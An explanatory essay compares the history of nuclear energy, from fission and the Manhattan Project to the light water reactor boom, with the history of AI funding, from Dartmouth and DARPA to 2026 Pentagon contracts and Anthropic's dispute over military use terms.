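# Nuclear energy and artificial intelligence: what the history of one can and cannot tell us about the other

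## What are the two technologies, and what happened when?

Nuclear energy is energy that comes from the nucleus, the dense core of an atom. States have used it in weapons since 1945 and in power stations since the mid-1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, writing programs or proving theorems. The two have almost nothing in common technically. People compare them because scientists expected early on that both would have large consequences, and because both drew in governments, armies and big companies.

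The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two technologies at length in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He chose the bomb as a case study for developers of AI and other new technologies because its makers knew the stakes in advance, historians have studied it closely, and five powers attempted it during the Second World War, which lets us see what each got wrong. He also warned that the cases differ, since AI is not in itself a weapon and its developers are more likely to be companies than states on the brink of total war.

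### Fission, uranium and plutonium

An atom has electrons around a nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the chemical element; uranium has 92. A nuclear reaction changes the nucleus and can release tens of millions of times more energy per atom than burning coal, which only rearranges electrons.

In fission, a heavy nucleus splits into two smaller ones, usually after a neutron strikes it, and releases energy and, typically, two or three neutrons. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 but, as Ord recounts, thought they were making new, heavier elements.

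The neutrons released when a nucleus splits can split other nuclei, causing a chain reaction. Physicists describe this with the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Some neutrons escape and other atoms absorb some, so *k* is always lower than the number of neutrons each fission releases. One fission leads to *k* fissions in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At exactly 1, called criticality, it just sustains itself. Above 1, it grows exponentially, and very fast. Ord estimates that splitting a useful amount of material requires scaling up from a single nucleus by more than 20 powers of ten. At *k* = 2, that takes only 67 generations.

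Few materials can sustain such a reaction. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 splits easily but makes up only 0.7% of the total. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting.

Enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort atoms by a very small difference in weight. Ord estimates that enrichment took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Most power reactors need uranium that is a few percent uranium-235, while a weapon needs a far higher share. The same kind of plant can supply both, which is why a country's enrichment plants attract so much suspicion abroad.

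A second route is plutonium, a heavier element that hardly occurs in nature and splits about as readily as uranium-235. It forms inside a reactor within days of uranium-238 absorbing a neutron. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them by ordinary chemical means, which is much easier than enrichment. A reactor therefore produces material that can go into bombs as well as heat, whether or not anyone wants that material.

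A reactor and a bomb depend on the same chain reaction. In a reactor, operators hold *k* at 1 with materials that absorb surplus neutrons, and heat comes out steadily for years. In a power station, that heat makes steam to drive a turbine. The economist Vernon Ruttan observed in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that American electricity companies did little nuclear research of their own because they saw a reactor as "just another way to boil water". In a bomb, *k* stays well above 1 for around a millionth of a second, until the material has blown itself apart. The fuel of an ordinary power reactor contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a bomb. The characteristic accident in such a reactor happens because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and let radioactive material escape.

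### Models, weights and compute

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers use a procedure to derive a program's rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. The program is usually a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A network that has gone through the machine learning procedure is called a model.

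Training is the procedure that finds the weights. They start out random. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with enormous quantities of data. For a language model, the kind behind the chatbot ChatGPT, the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict the next fragment of a word. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody specifies what the finished weights should be, so developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it.

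Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Training takes a great deal of compute in one stretch, while running a model takes a little each time. The developer charges for this use by the token, or word fragment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's newest model.

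Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. New open-weight models appear often. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily log of AI news, lists Amazon's first, Ergo, as released at the start of December 2026.

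Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Much of what they sell is for use as AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. It takes an action, receives the result and picks the next action, with little or no human help. Agents can work for a long time. In tests before its release, Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the long proof so that a computer can check every step.

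Economists call something a general-purpose technology if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts inventions in the fields that use it. They often shorten the term to GPT, but the full term is clearer in discussions of AI because GPT also means "generative pre-trained transformer" in the names of OpenAI's models. Electricity is the standard example. Ruttan included nuclear power in his list of six general-purpose technologies, along with aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries, though whether it belongs there is debatable.

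### The two histories side by side

The rows below follow the calendar, so entries in the same row happened at roughly the same time.

| Nuclear energy | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| 1896: Henri Becquerel discovers radioactivity, the radiation that some atoms give off unprompted | |
| 1932: James Chadwick discovers the neutron | |
| December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | |
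| 2 December 1942: Fermi's team starts the first reactor, in Chicago | 1943: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe an artificial neuron |
| 1945: the United States tests an atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August | |
| 1954 to 1957: the first power stations open in the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States | 1956: a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field |
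| 1970s: world output grows fast, but US expansion halts by the end of the decade | Mid-1970s: first funding slump |
| 1980s: output keeps growing as earlier projects reach completion | Late 1980s: second funding slump |
| Mid-1990s: nuclear power's share of world electricity peaks at about 17% | |
| 2011: accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan; world output falls sharply | 2012: deep learning wins a leading image-recognition contest |
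| | 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer |
| | November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2025: record output, but only about 9% of world electricity | December 2026: ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users |

Some of the AI entries need explanation. McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a logician, showed on paper that networks of simple on-off units could carry out logical operations. Today's neural networks use descendants of these units, but McCulloch and Pitts had no method for training theirs. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. The idea was decades old by 2012, when a University of Toronto team used it to win the ImageNet contest by a wide margin and much of the field changed direction. The transformer is a neural network design that processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. This suits chips that do many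 calculations in parallel, and it made much larger language models practical.

The date of nuclear power's slowdown depends on what one counts. Ruttan writes that expansion in the United States had stopped by the end of the 1970s. According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), world output grew rapidly through the 1970s and 1980s and slowed only after that. Both can be right, because a reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades. The number of reactors under construction began to fall before output growth slowed. There were 234 in 1979 and 73 in July 2026, according to figures that Green's *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026) cites from the latest *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey. The July 2026 number is the highest since 1987.

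Nuclear power stations generated 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but their share of electricity fell because total supply grew faster. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, puts that share at 9%, and Green, who campaigns against nuclear power, puts it at 8.8%. It is reassuring that sources with opposing positions nearly agree on the figure. For the future, the association considers a tripling of capacity by 2050 achievable if governments meet their targets, while Green expects sluggish growth at best.

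The AI column is much harder to keep up to date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026. OpenAI announced its next models eight days later in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judging by the date on Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). Google released a voice system, Gemini 4 Live, in the first week of December, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly round-up.

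User numbers change almost as quickly. At the end of July OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users (AFP, in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots* (Faisal, 2026), citing a company briefing, reports that by early December ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers. ChatGPT reached these numbers within about four years of its release, while nuclear power took about four decades to get from its first stations to its highest share of world electricity.

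AI developers have also shown signs of restraint. According to a November report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic has delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and about AI that improves itself. FORSMILE notes that OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. It is too early to tell whether these are short interruptions or the start of something longer. The nuclear industry had no such warning. In the mid-1970s, with oil scarce, American nuclear power looked ready for rapid growth, and Ruttan calls the halt that followed "completely unexpected". Anyone who had extended the nuclear column from that point would have been badly wrong, and many people now want to extend the AI column. Which features of the nuclear column, if any, help predict how the AI column will continue?

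## How did nuclear physics become a weapon and then a power industry?

Physicists and engineers built a bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the first nuclear power station nine years after that. Physics made each step possible, but governments largely decided when it happened, because they paid for most of the work. Until the mid-1950s they paid mainly for military reasons, which shaped the reactors that electricity companies later bought.

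### From fission to a government programme

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, while living in Britain, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea a year later. Neither could do much with it because they knew of no suitable reaction in which one neutron frees several more. Szilard searched for one by experiment and failed. Fission turned out to be such a reaction. When news of it became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Ord concludes that the idea was very easy to reach for anyone who knew about fission.

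In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions. German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards.

The United States moved more slowly, and its government did nothing serious for about half a year after the discovery. Then a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein reached President Franklin Roosevelt, who set up a Uranium Committee in response in October 1939. For the next three years the government made only a minor commitment, spending about $15 million in total. It committed fully in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got high priority for scarce supplies. Over the following three years it spent about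 $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

British physicists did much to bring about the change. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than others had assumed. The MAUD Committee, a British group, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical, though its cost estimates were much too low. Britain sent the report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case for a bomb in Washington.

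Ord thinks that individuals like these may have moved the date of the first bomb by a year or more. His view can't be tested, but the spending record fits it. The United States spent very little for three years and then built an industry in the next three, with many of the same scientists. Proof that the physics worked did not trigger the change. The country had committed itself by September 1942, when Groves took over, but Fermi's team did not achieve a sustained chain reaction until 2 December.

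### What the money bought

The American programme cost $1.83 billion from 1939 to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Elsewhere Ord gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP (0.05%), but that is inconsistent with his own totals, because the programme cost about 0.75% of a year's GDP and half of the money was spent in 1944.

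The cost was affordable for a country at war. It equalled nine days of American war spending, and the armed forces spent nearly three times as much on clothing. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand people in the United States. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on it in total.

Most of them were building or running factories. Ord's breakdown of the costs, which includes the last months of 1945, looks like this:

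| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: mainly plants for enriching uranium | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington: reactors and plants for making plutonium | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: the laboratory that designed the bombs | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Air Force bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

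All the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, came to only 8% of the money. About two thirds went to construction and the other third to running the facilities.

Science was a larger part of the problem than its share of spending. Ord distinguishes between insight and grind. Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labour. Budgets are a better measure of grind than of insight, because scientists' salaries are small compared with the price of a factory. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part. No government could have found many more of the best scientists within six years, whatever it paid, and other war projects such as radar needed them too.

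Ord drew a tree of what a country needed to build the bomb. It needed all three of the basic scientific ideas, a major political commitment and a successful development programme, but development could succeed with either a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb. The uranium route was simple in concept but needed enormous plants, so it took mostly laborious effort. The plutonium route was cheaper but needed much more insight.

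"And" branches make a project fragile, since one missing item is enough to stop it, while "or" branches give it a second chance if somebody pays for both routes. The United States paid for both, and it also tried several methods of enrichment at the same time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each route had a 40% chance of missing the war, and that the two chances were independent. The chance that both would miss it would then be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Both routes produced bombs in time, and the United States dropped them three days apart. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the other and yielded fewer bombs, so planners would have skipped it if they could have foreseen the results in 1942.

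### Why only one of five powers succeeded

Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had nuclear programmes during the war. Britain led in theory in 1941, but it could not spare the industrial capacity to build enrichment plants, so it joined forces with the Americans. Japan had about 100 researchers and very little uranium. The Soviet Union cut back its programme when Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Soviet scientists were also short of uranium. Until spies brought them British and American results, they wrongly believed that any reactor would need enriched fuel.

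Germany is the most instructive case because it started early and had the means. It spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. By April 1942 its physicists had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did. They never asked for much more support, although Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the programme, realised after the war that this result would have justified it. They had also mismeasured graphite, one of the two practical materials for slowing neutrons in a reactor, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The German reactor never reached criticality.

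Germany had also weakened its own expertise in nuclear physics. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated, and some of them later worked on the Allied bomb.

The tree explains how the programmes could fail for such different reasons, since each lacked something essential. It does not show which requirement mattered most. Ord rated the difficulty of each requirement partly by how many countries failed at it, so his ratings cannot independently explain those failures. With five programmes and one success, any ranking of causes is partly guesswork. The evidence is clearest for political commitment, because even the American programme got little done without it.

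### A reactor for submarines

All five powers began work on reactors as research tools and possible sources of energy, before they knew that a reactor would also make material for a weapon. During the war, making that material took priority over producing energy. The reactors at Hanford were built to make plutonium, and their operators discharged the heat into the Columbia River as waste.

In 1946 Congress moved nuclear work from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had a monopoly on fissile material and strict control over research. It also had to both promote and regulate nuclear technology, two jobs that later proved hard to combine. According to Ruttan's *Military Procurement and Technology Development* (2005), neither the Commission nor the electricity companies showed much enthusiasm for nuclear power at first.

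The Navy had a more pressing use for a reactor. A diesel engine needs air, so a diesel submarine has to come up regularly, while a nuclear submarine can stay under water for weeks. The Navy was willing to pay a great deal for that advantage, so its reactor did not have to produce power as cheaply as coal. In 1950 it chose a light water reactor for its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*.

Light water is ordinary water. In this kind of reactor, it carries away heat and acts as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a blog post on British reactor policy, explains that water is cheap and removes heat very well but absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched fuel and a fairly small core. Neither requirement was a drawback for a submarine, because the military already had enriched uranium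 and the Navy wanted a small core.

Engineers developed two versions of the light-water reactor. In the pressurised water reactor, which Westinghouse built for the Navy, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and this water heats a second circuit to make steam. In the boiling water reactor, which General Electric sold, the water boils in the core and the steam goes directly to the turbine.

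The first large American nuclear power station grew out of the Navy's reactor work. The Commission agreed with the electricity company Duquesne Light to build a pressurised water reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, a decision Ruttan calls a direct consequence of the Navy's choice in 1950. Hyman Rickover, the officer behind the *Nautilus*, led the naval reactor group that oversaw the project, and the station opened in 1957.

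### Atoms for Peace and the first power stations

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave a speech to the United Nations that became known as "Atoms for Peace". People remember it mostly for proposing an international atomic agency, but Ruttan writes that it also committed the United States to a much more active part in developing commercial nuclear power. In 1954 Congress loosened the government's monopoly and told the Commission to begin licensing private power plants. At the end of that year, under pressure from Congress and the power industry, the Commission announced a programme to help companies build demonstration reactors.

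*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, gives two official aims for this policy, which were to provide cheap energy for American industry and to keep the United States competitive in nuclear technology. Two competitors opened nuclear power stations before Shippingport. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the grid in 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall, a much larger station, in 1956.

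Calder Hall shows how closely the civilian and military programmes were still connected. Its reactors were meant mainly to make plutonium for British bombs, and the electricity was a useful by-product. They used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant. This combination works with natural uranium, which suited a country with little enrichment capacity. According to *Pressuring light water* in Nuclear Engineering International, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors like these seemed likely to dominate.

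Ruttan is sure that nuclear power would not have come about without the bomb. He cites the writer Robert Pool, who argues that the United States would not have built enrichment plants without a weapons programme, and that without enriched uranium it would probably not have had a nuclear navy or a nuclear power programme.

The argument is convincing for the light water reactor but weaker for nuclear power in general, because Fermi's first reactor and Calder Hall both ran on natural uranium, and physicists had power stations in mind before they had heard of plutonium. A slower path without enrichment seems at least possible. Someone would still have had to pay for decades of research without a weapon to justify the expense, and private companies were not offering to.

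### Who paid and who carried the risk

Electricity companies in the 1950s had good reasons not to buy a reactor, even though the technology existed. The design might not work, an accident might bankrupt the owner, and nobody knew what a full-sized plant would cost. Public policy reduced each of these risks.

The government paid for much of the research. Gillespie and colleagues estimate that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of federal research and development spending just after the war, and about 10% by the early 1960s. Around 40% of the Commission's research money went to power reactors. The demonstration programme then brought reactor makers and electricity companies together to gain experience building and running a plant, with the government sharing the cost.

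Companies could not buy enough insurance against nuclear accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act capped what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident, with the federal government covering damages above the cap. Congress meant it to be temporary but has kept extending it. The guarantee costs the government nothing in a year without a serious accident, so its value as a subsidy is very hard to calculate. Gillespie and colleagues report estimates that, up to 2005, it was worth at least as much as everything the Commission had spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though they call the figure highly uncertain.

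State price regulation was another, less visible protection. American electricity companies were local monopolies, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs plus a return on their investment. A company that built an expensive plant could normally count it as part of that investment and charge customers accordingly. *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, calls this "a de facto insurance policy" for companies that took on an experimental technology.

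AIER criticizes nuclear power as a "government-enabled industry." Gillespie and colleagues, who were working for the government, see the same record as a success because it led to private investment 21 years after Fermi's first reactor. Both agree that the industry would not have grown as it did on private money alone.

The manufacturers themselves took on the last risk, the price of a plant. In 1963 General Electric offered Jersey Central Power and Light a complete power station, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price. The industry called this a turnkey contract, because the buyer only had to turn the key. Oyster Creek was the first full-scale reactor ordered without the Commission's involvement. Westinghouse soon made similar offers, and the two companies built 14 turnkey plants and lost a great deal of money on them. In return they became the market leaders, and their two kinds of light water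 reactor became the standard.

### Did the Navy's choice lock in the wrong reactor?

In 1962 the United States had seven prototype power plants that used various coolants and moderators. By the middle of the decade, Ruttan writes, the experimenting was over. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Cowan argued that this was a case of lock-in, in which an early lead makes one technology dominant even if a rival would have been better in the long run.

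Lock-in can happen when a technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first reactor of type A and the first of type B each cost 100. Each time the number built doubles, the cost of type A falls by 10% and the cost of type B by 20%. A navy has already paid for eight reactors of type A, which is three doublings, so type A now costs about 73. Nobody has built a type B, so the first one still costs 100. A company that wants a single reactor therefore buys type A, and its order makes type A cheaper still. But the eighth reactor of type B would have cost about 51. The market settles on the worse design even though every buyer has chosen sensibly, because no buyer wants to pay for the expensive early units of the better one.

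Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies" and that it dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily.

Gillespie and colleagues instead describe these years as a competition that light water won. The Commission tested heavy water reactors, sodium-cooled reactors and several other types, and light water proved the most economical and reliable in both the experiments and the demonstration plants. After the other types failed in the second round of demonstrations, the Commission concentrated on light water. But the competition was hardly fair, since light water had already had years of naval money and attention. We would expect it to do well whether it was the best design or merely the most developed.

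The history of costs also complicates the lock-in argument. In the simple example, type A stays ahead because it keeps getting cheaper. American light water reactors got more expensive to build over time, so falling construction costs cannot have kept rivals out. If there was lock-in, it must have come from something else, such as trained engineers, working suppliers and the confidence of buyers who had seen the type run.

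Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubt that lock-in does much harm, distinguished three kinds of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Sometimes history decides between equally good options, and nobody loses. Sometimes people choose well on the information they have but regret it later, when changing course would be expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis see real inefficiency only in the third kind, where people fail to get a better outcome that was within reach. *Path dependence* (2011), a post on an economics blog, grants that there is a reasonable case for lock-in in nuclear power but insists on applying these distinctions to it.

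Light water seems to fit the middle description best, if it was a mistake at all. A company choosing a reactor in 1963 had much better evidence for light water than for anything else. A more patient government could have paid for longer trials of the alternatives, but it had no strong reason to expect a better result from them.

Later events do not settle the matter. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that American electricity executives, when surveyed about future plants, rejected radical alternatives and asked for improved light water designs. That may show that light water is good, or only that people prefer what they know. Other countries offer a rough test, because some supported different reactors for decades. Canada developed a heavy water reactor that works well and still uses it, so at least one alternative was viable. Britain stayed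 with gas cooling, which had looked promising in the 1950s, but the results were disappointing. Its second generation of stations suffered long delays, and it then ordered a pressurised water reactor.

There is good evidence that the Navy's decision determined which reactor most of the world uses. It is less certain that the decision also determined how well nuclear power did, because nobody knows how a different reactor would have performed with the same support.

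### The ordering boom

Once the turnkey plants had established light water reactors, orders came very fast. American demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every ten years, and power companies needed large new plants of some kind. In the 12 years after the Oyster Creek order, they ordered another 222 gigawatts of nuclear capacity (a large reactor produces about one gigawatt). Other industrial countries were investing as well, and several, including France, West Germany and Japan, built light water reactors under American licences.

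Many American buyers were new to this kind of work. About half of the companies that invested in nuclear plants bought only one reactor, and only about a tenth managed the construction or engineering themselves. The buyers expected larger reactors to produce cheaper electricity, so they ordered bigger and more complicated designs. They also took the turnkey prices as a guide to what a reactor cost, although the manufacturers were losing money at those prices. After the manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices, orders kept rising, and the buyers now carried the risk of cost overruns.

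In their 1978 book *Light Water*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian blamed excessive optimism for economic forecasts that did not come true on time. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, replies that much of the optimism was technically justified and that outside market forces spoiled the economics. Either way, buyers had little evidence to check their hopes against, because the earliest commercial plants were not ready until 1968 and 1969. By the time the first full-scale reactors of both types were running, American companies had already ordered 70 gigawatts more.

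## Did AI pass through the same stages in the same order?

Nuclear energy went from science to a weapon and then to an industry, but AI developed differently. Foundations and companies launched the field, and the American armed forces then provided most of its funding for decades but got little they could use in war. After 2012, companies took the lead and sold AI to the public, and the armed forces returned as customers.

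### Military money without a weapon

AI's first grant was private and small. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues, including Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support the Dartmouth workshop, and it gave $7,500. The companies paid their own researchers. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, the idea of AI came from the private sector, but the field's growth depended largely on public money.

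AI researchers received military money almost at once. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in formal logic and is regarded by many people as the first successful AI program. When McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, a laboratory that depended on military funds gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. AI was not unusual in this, since military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research money in the 1950s.

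The Navy also helped to pay for the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. SNAC's archive record *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* lists the Office of Naval Research and an Air Force centre as the machine's sponsors. Rosenblatt added a way to train the network, which McCulloch and Pitts had lacked. Photocells registered a pattern, the machine assigned it to a class, and motors adjusted the weights if the answer was wrong. The machine could learn only simple distinctions, and by the end of the 1960s most AI researchers preferred programs with hand-written rules.

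The scale of AI funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its first head, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as a key to better command and control of forces, but he left researchers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford largely free to choose their problems. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. IBM, the obvious private funder, had lost interest. An internal report of about 1960 had advised the company against broad support for AI.

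Researchers lost some of this freedom after 1969, when Congress limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. In 1973 a sceptical British review by the mathematician James Lighthill raised further doubts in Washington, and DARPA began to ask for results.

Spin-offs, civilian products that grow out of military research or purchasing, could take decades to appear. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition. It wanted a system with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that could understand a few different speakers if there was no background noise. One system from Carnegie Mellon University came close to the target and may have beaten it, but researchers quarrelled over the tests and DARPA cancelled the follow-up. Two graduate students in the programme, James and Janet Baker, had tried a purely statistical method that calculated how likely one word was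 to follow another. Developers now train language models on a distantly related prediction task. The Bakers founded a company in 1982 and won DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997, 26 years after the DARPA programme began, they launched a dictation program for ordinary continuous speech.

DARPA made its biggest bet in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years developing chips, computer designs and AI software in parallel. DARPA promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle and the Navy a battle management system. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weak parts and continued the strong ones under the name of high performance computing.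 Several companies had begun to sell expensive computers designed for AI, but that market collapsed when ordinary workstations caught up. The armed forces still got some useful tools in these years, such as DART, a program that helped plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War.

Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council's breakdown by agency implies that the Pentagon provided about 84% of the money in both years. This was a lot of money for a small field, but the 1988 total was only about 0.005% of US GDP, compared with about 0.4% for the atomic bomb project at its peak. The military stage of nuclear energy was a short, enormous effort to produce one weapon, while AI's looked more like patronage. For decades, the Pentagon funded AI research that cost little by its standards and trained much of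 the American AI profession.

### Chips made for video games

The military had little to do with the 2012 breakthrough in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team that won that year's ImageNet contest, had moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want military funding. Canadian civilian research bodies supported him while most of the field had given up on neural networks. His students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained the winning network in under a week on two Nvidia graphics cards sold for playing video games.

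A video game has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, so a graphics chip does many simple calculations at the same time. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. People who wanted better-looking games had already paid for well over a decade of improvements to the hardware that AI turned out to need.

Companies then took over. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up in 2013 and published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT directly to the public. The Pentagon got it much later. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), officials announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had joined the department's general AI portal, almost four years after its public release. Nuclear energy, by contrast, reached the military first, and the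 first power station opened nine years after the first bomb.

### The armed forces as customers

The Pentagon returned to AI in earnest with Project Maven in 2017. Analysts could not watch all the video that American drones recorded, and Maven was meant to use new image-recognition methods to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees signed a protest in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, and other contractors continued the work.

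By 2025 the leading companies were much more willing to work with the military. In July, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would develop AI tools for national security missions under contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely the companies and the military came to work together, based on records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The records also show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Developers train their public models to decline some requests, which a military customer does not want.

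In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon openly disputed who decides how the military may use an AI model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account, explains that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused. The Pentagon would not let a private contractor set limits on its operations, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

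On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to a Washington Post report of 4 March, cited by Hendrix in *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, the United States was already using Claude in its war against Iran.

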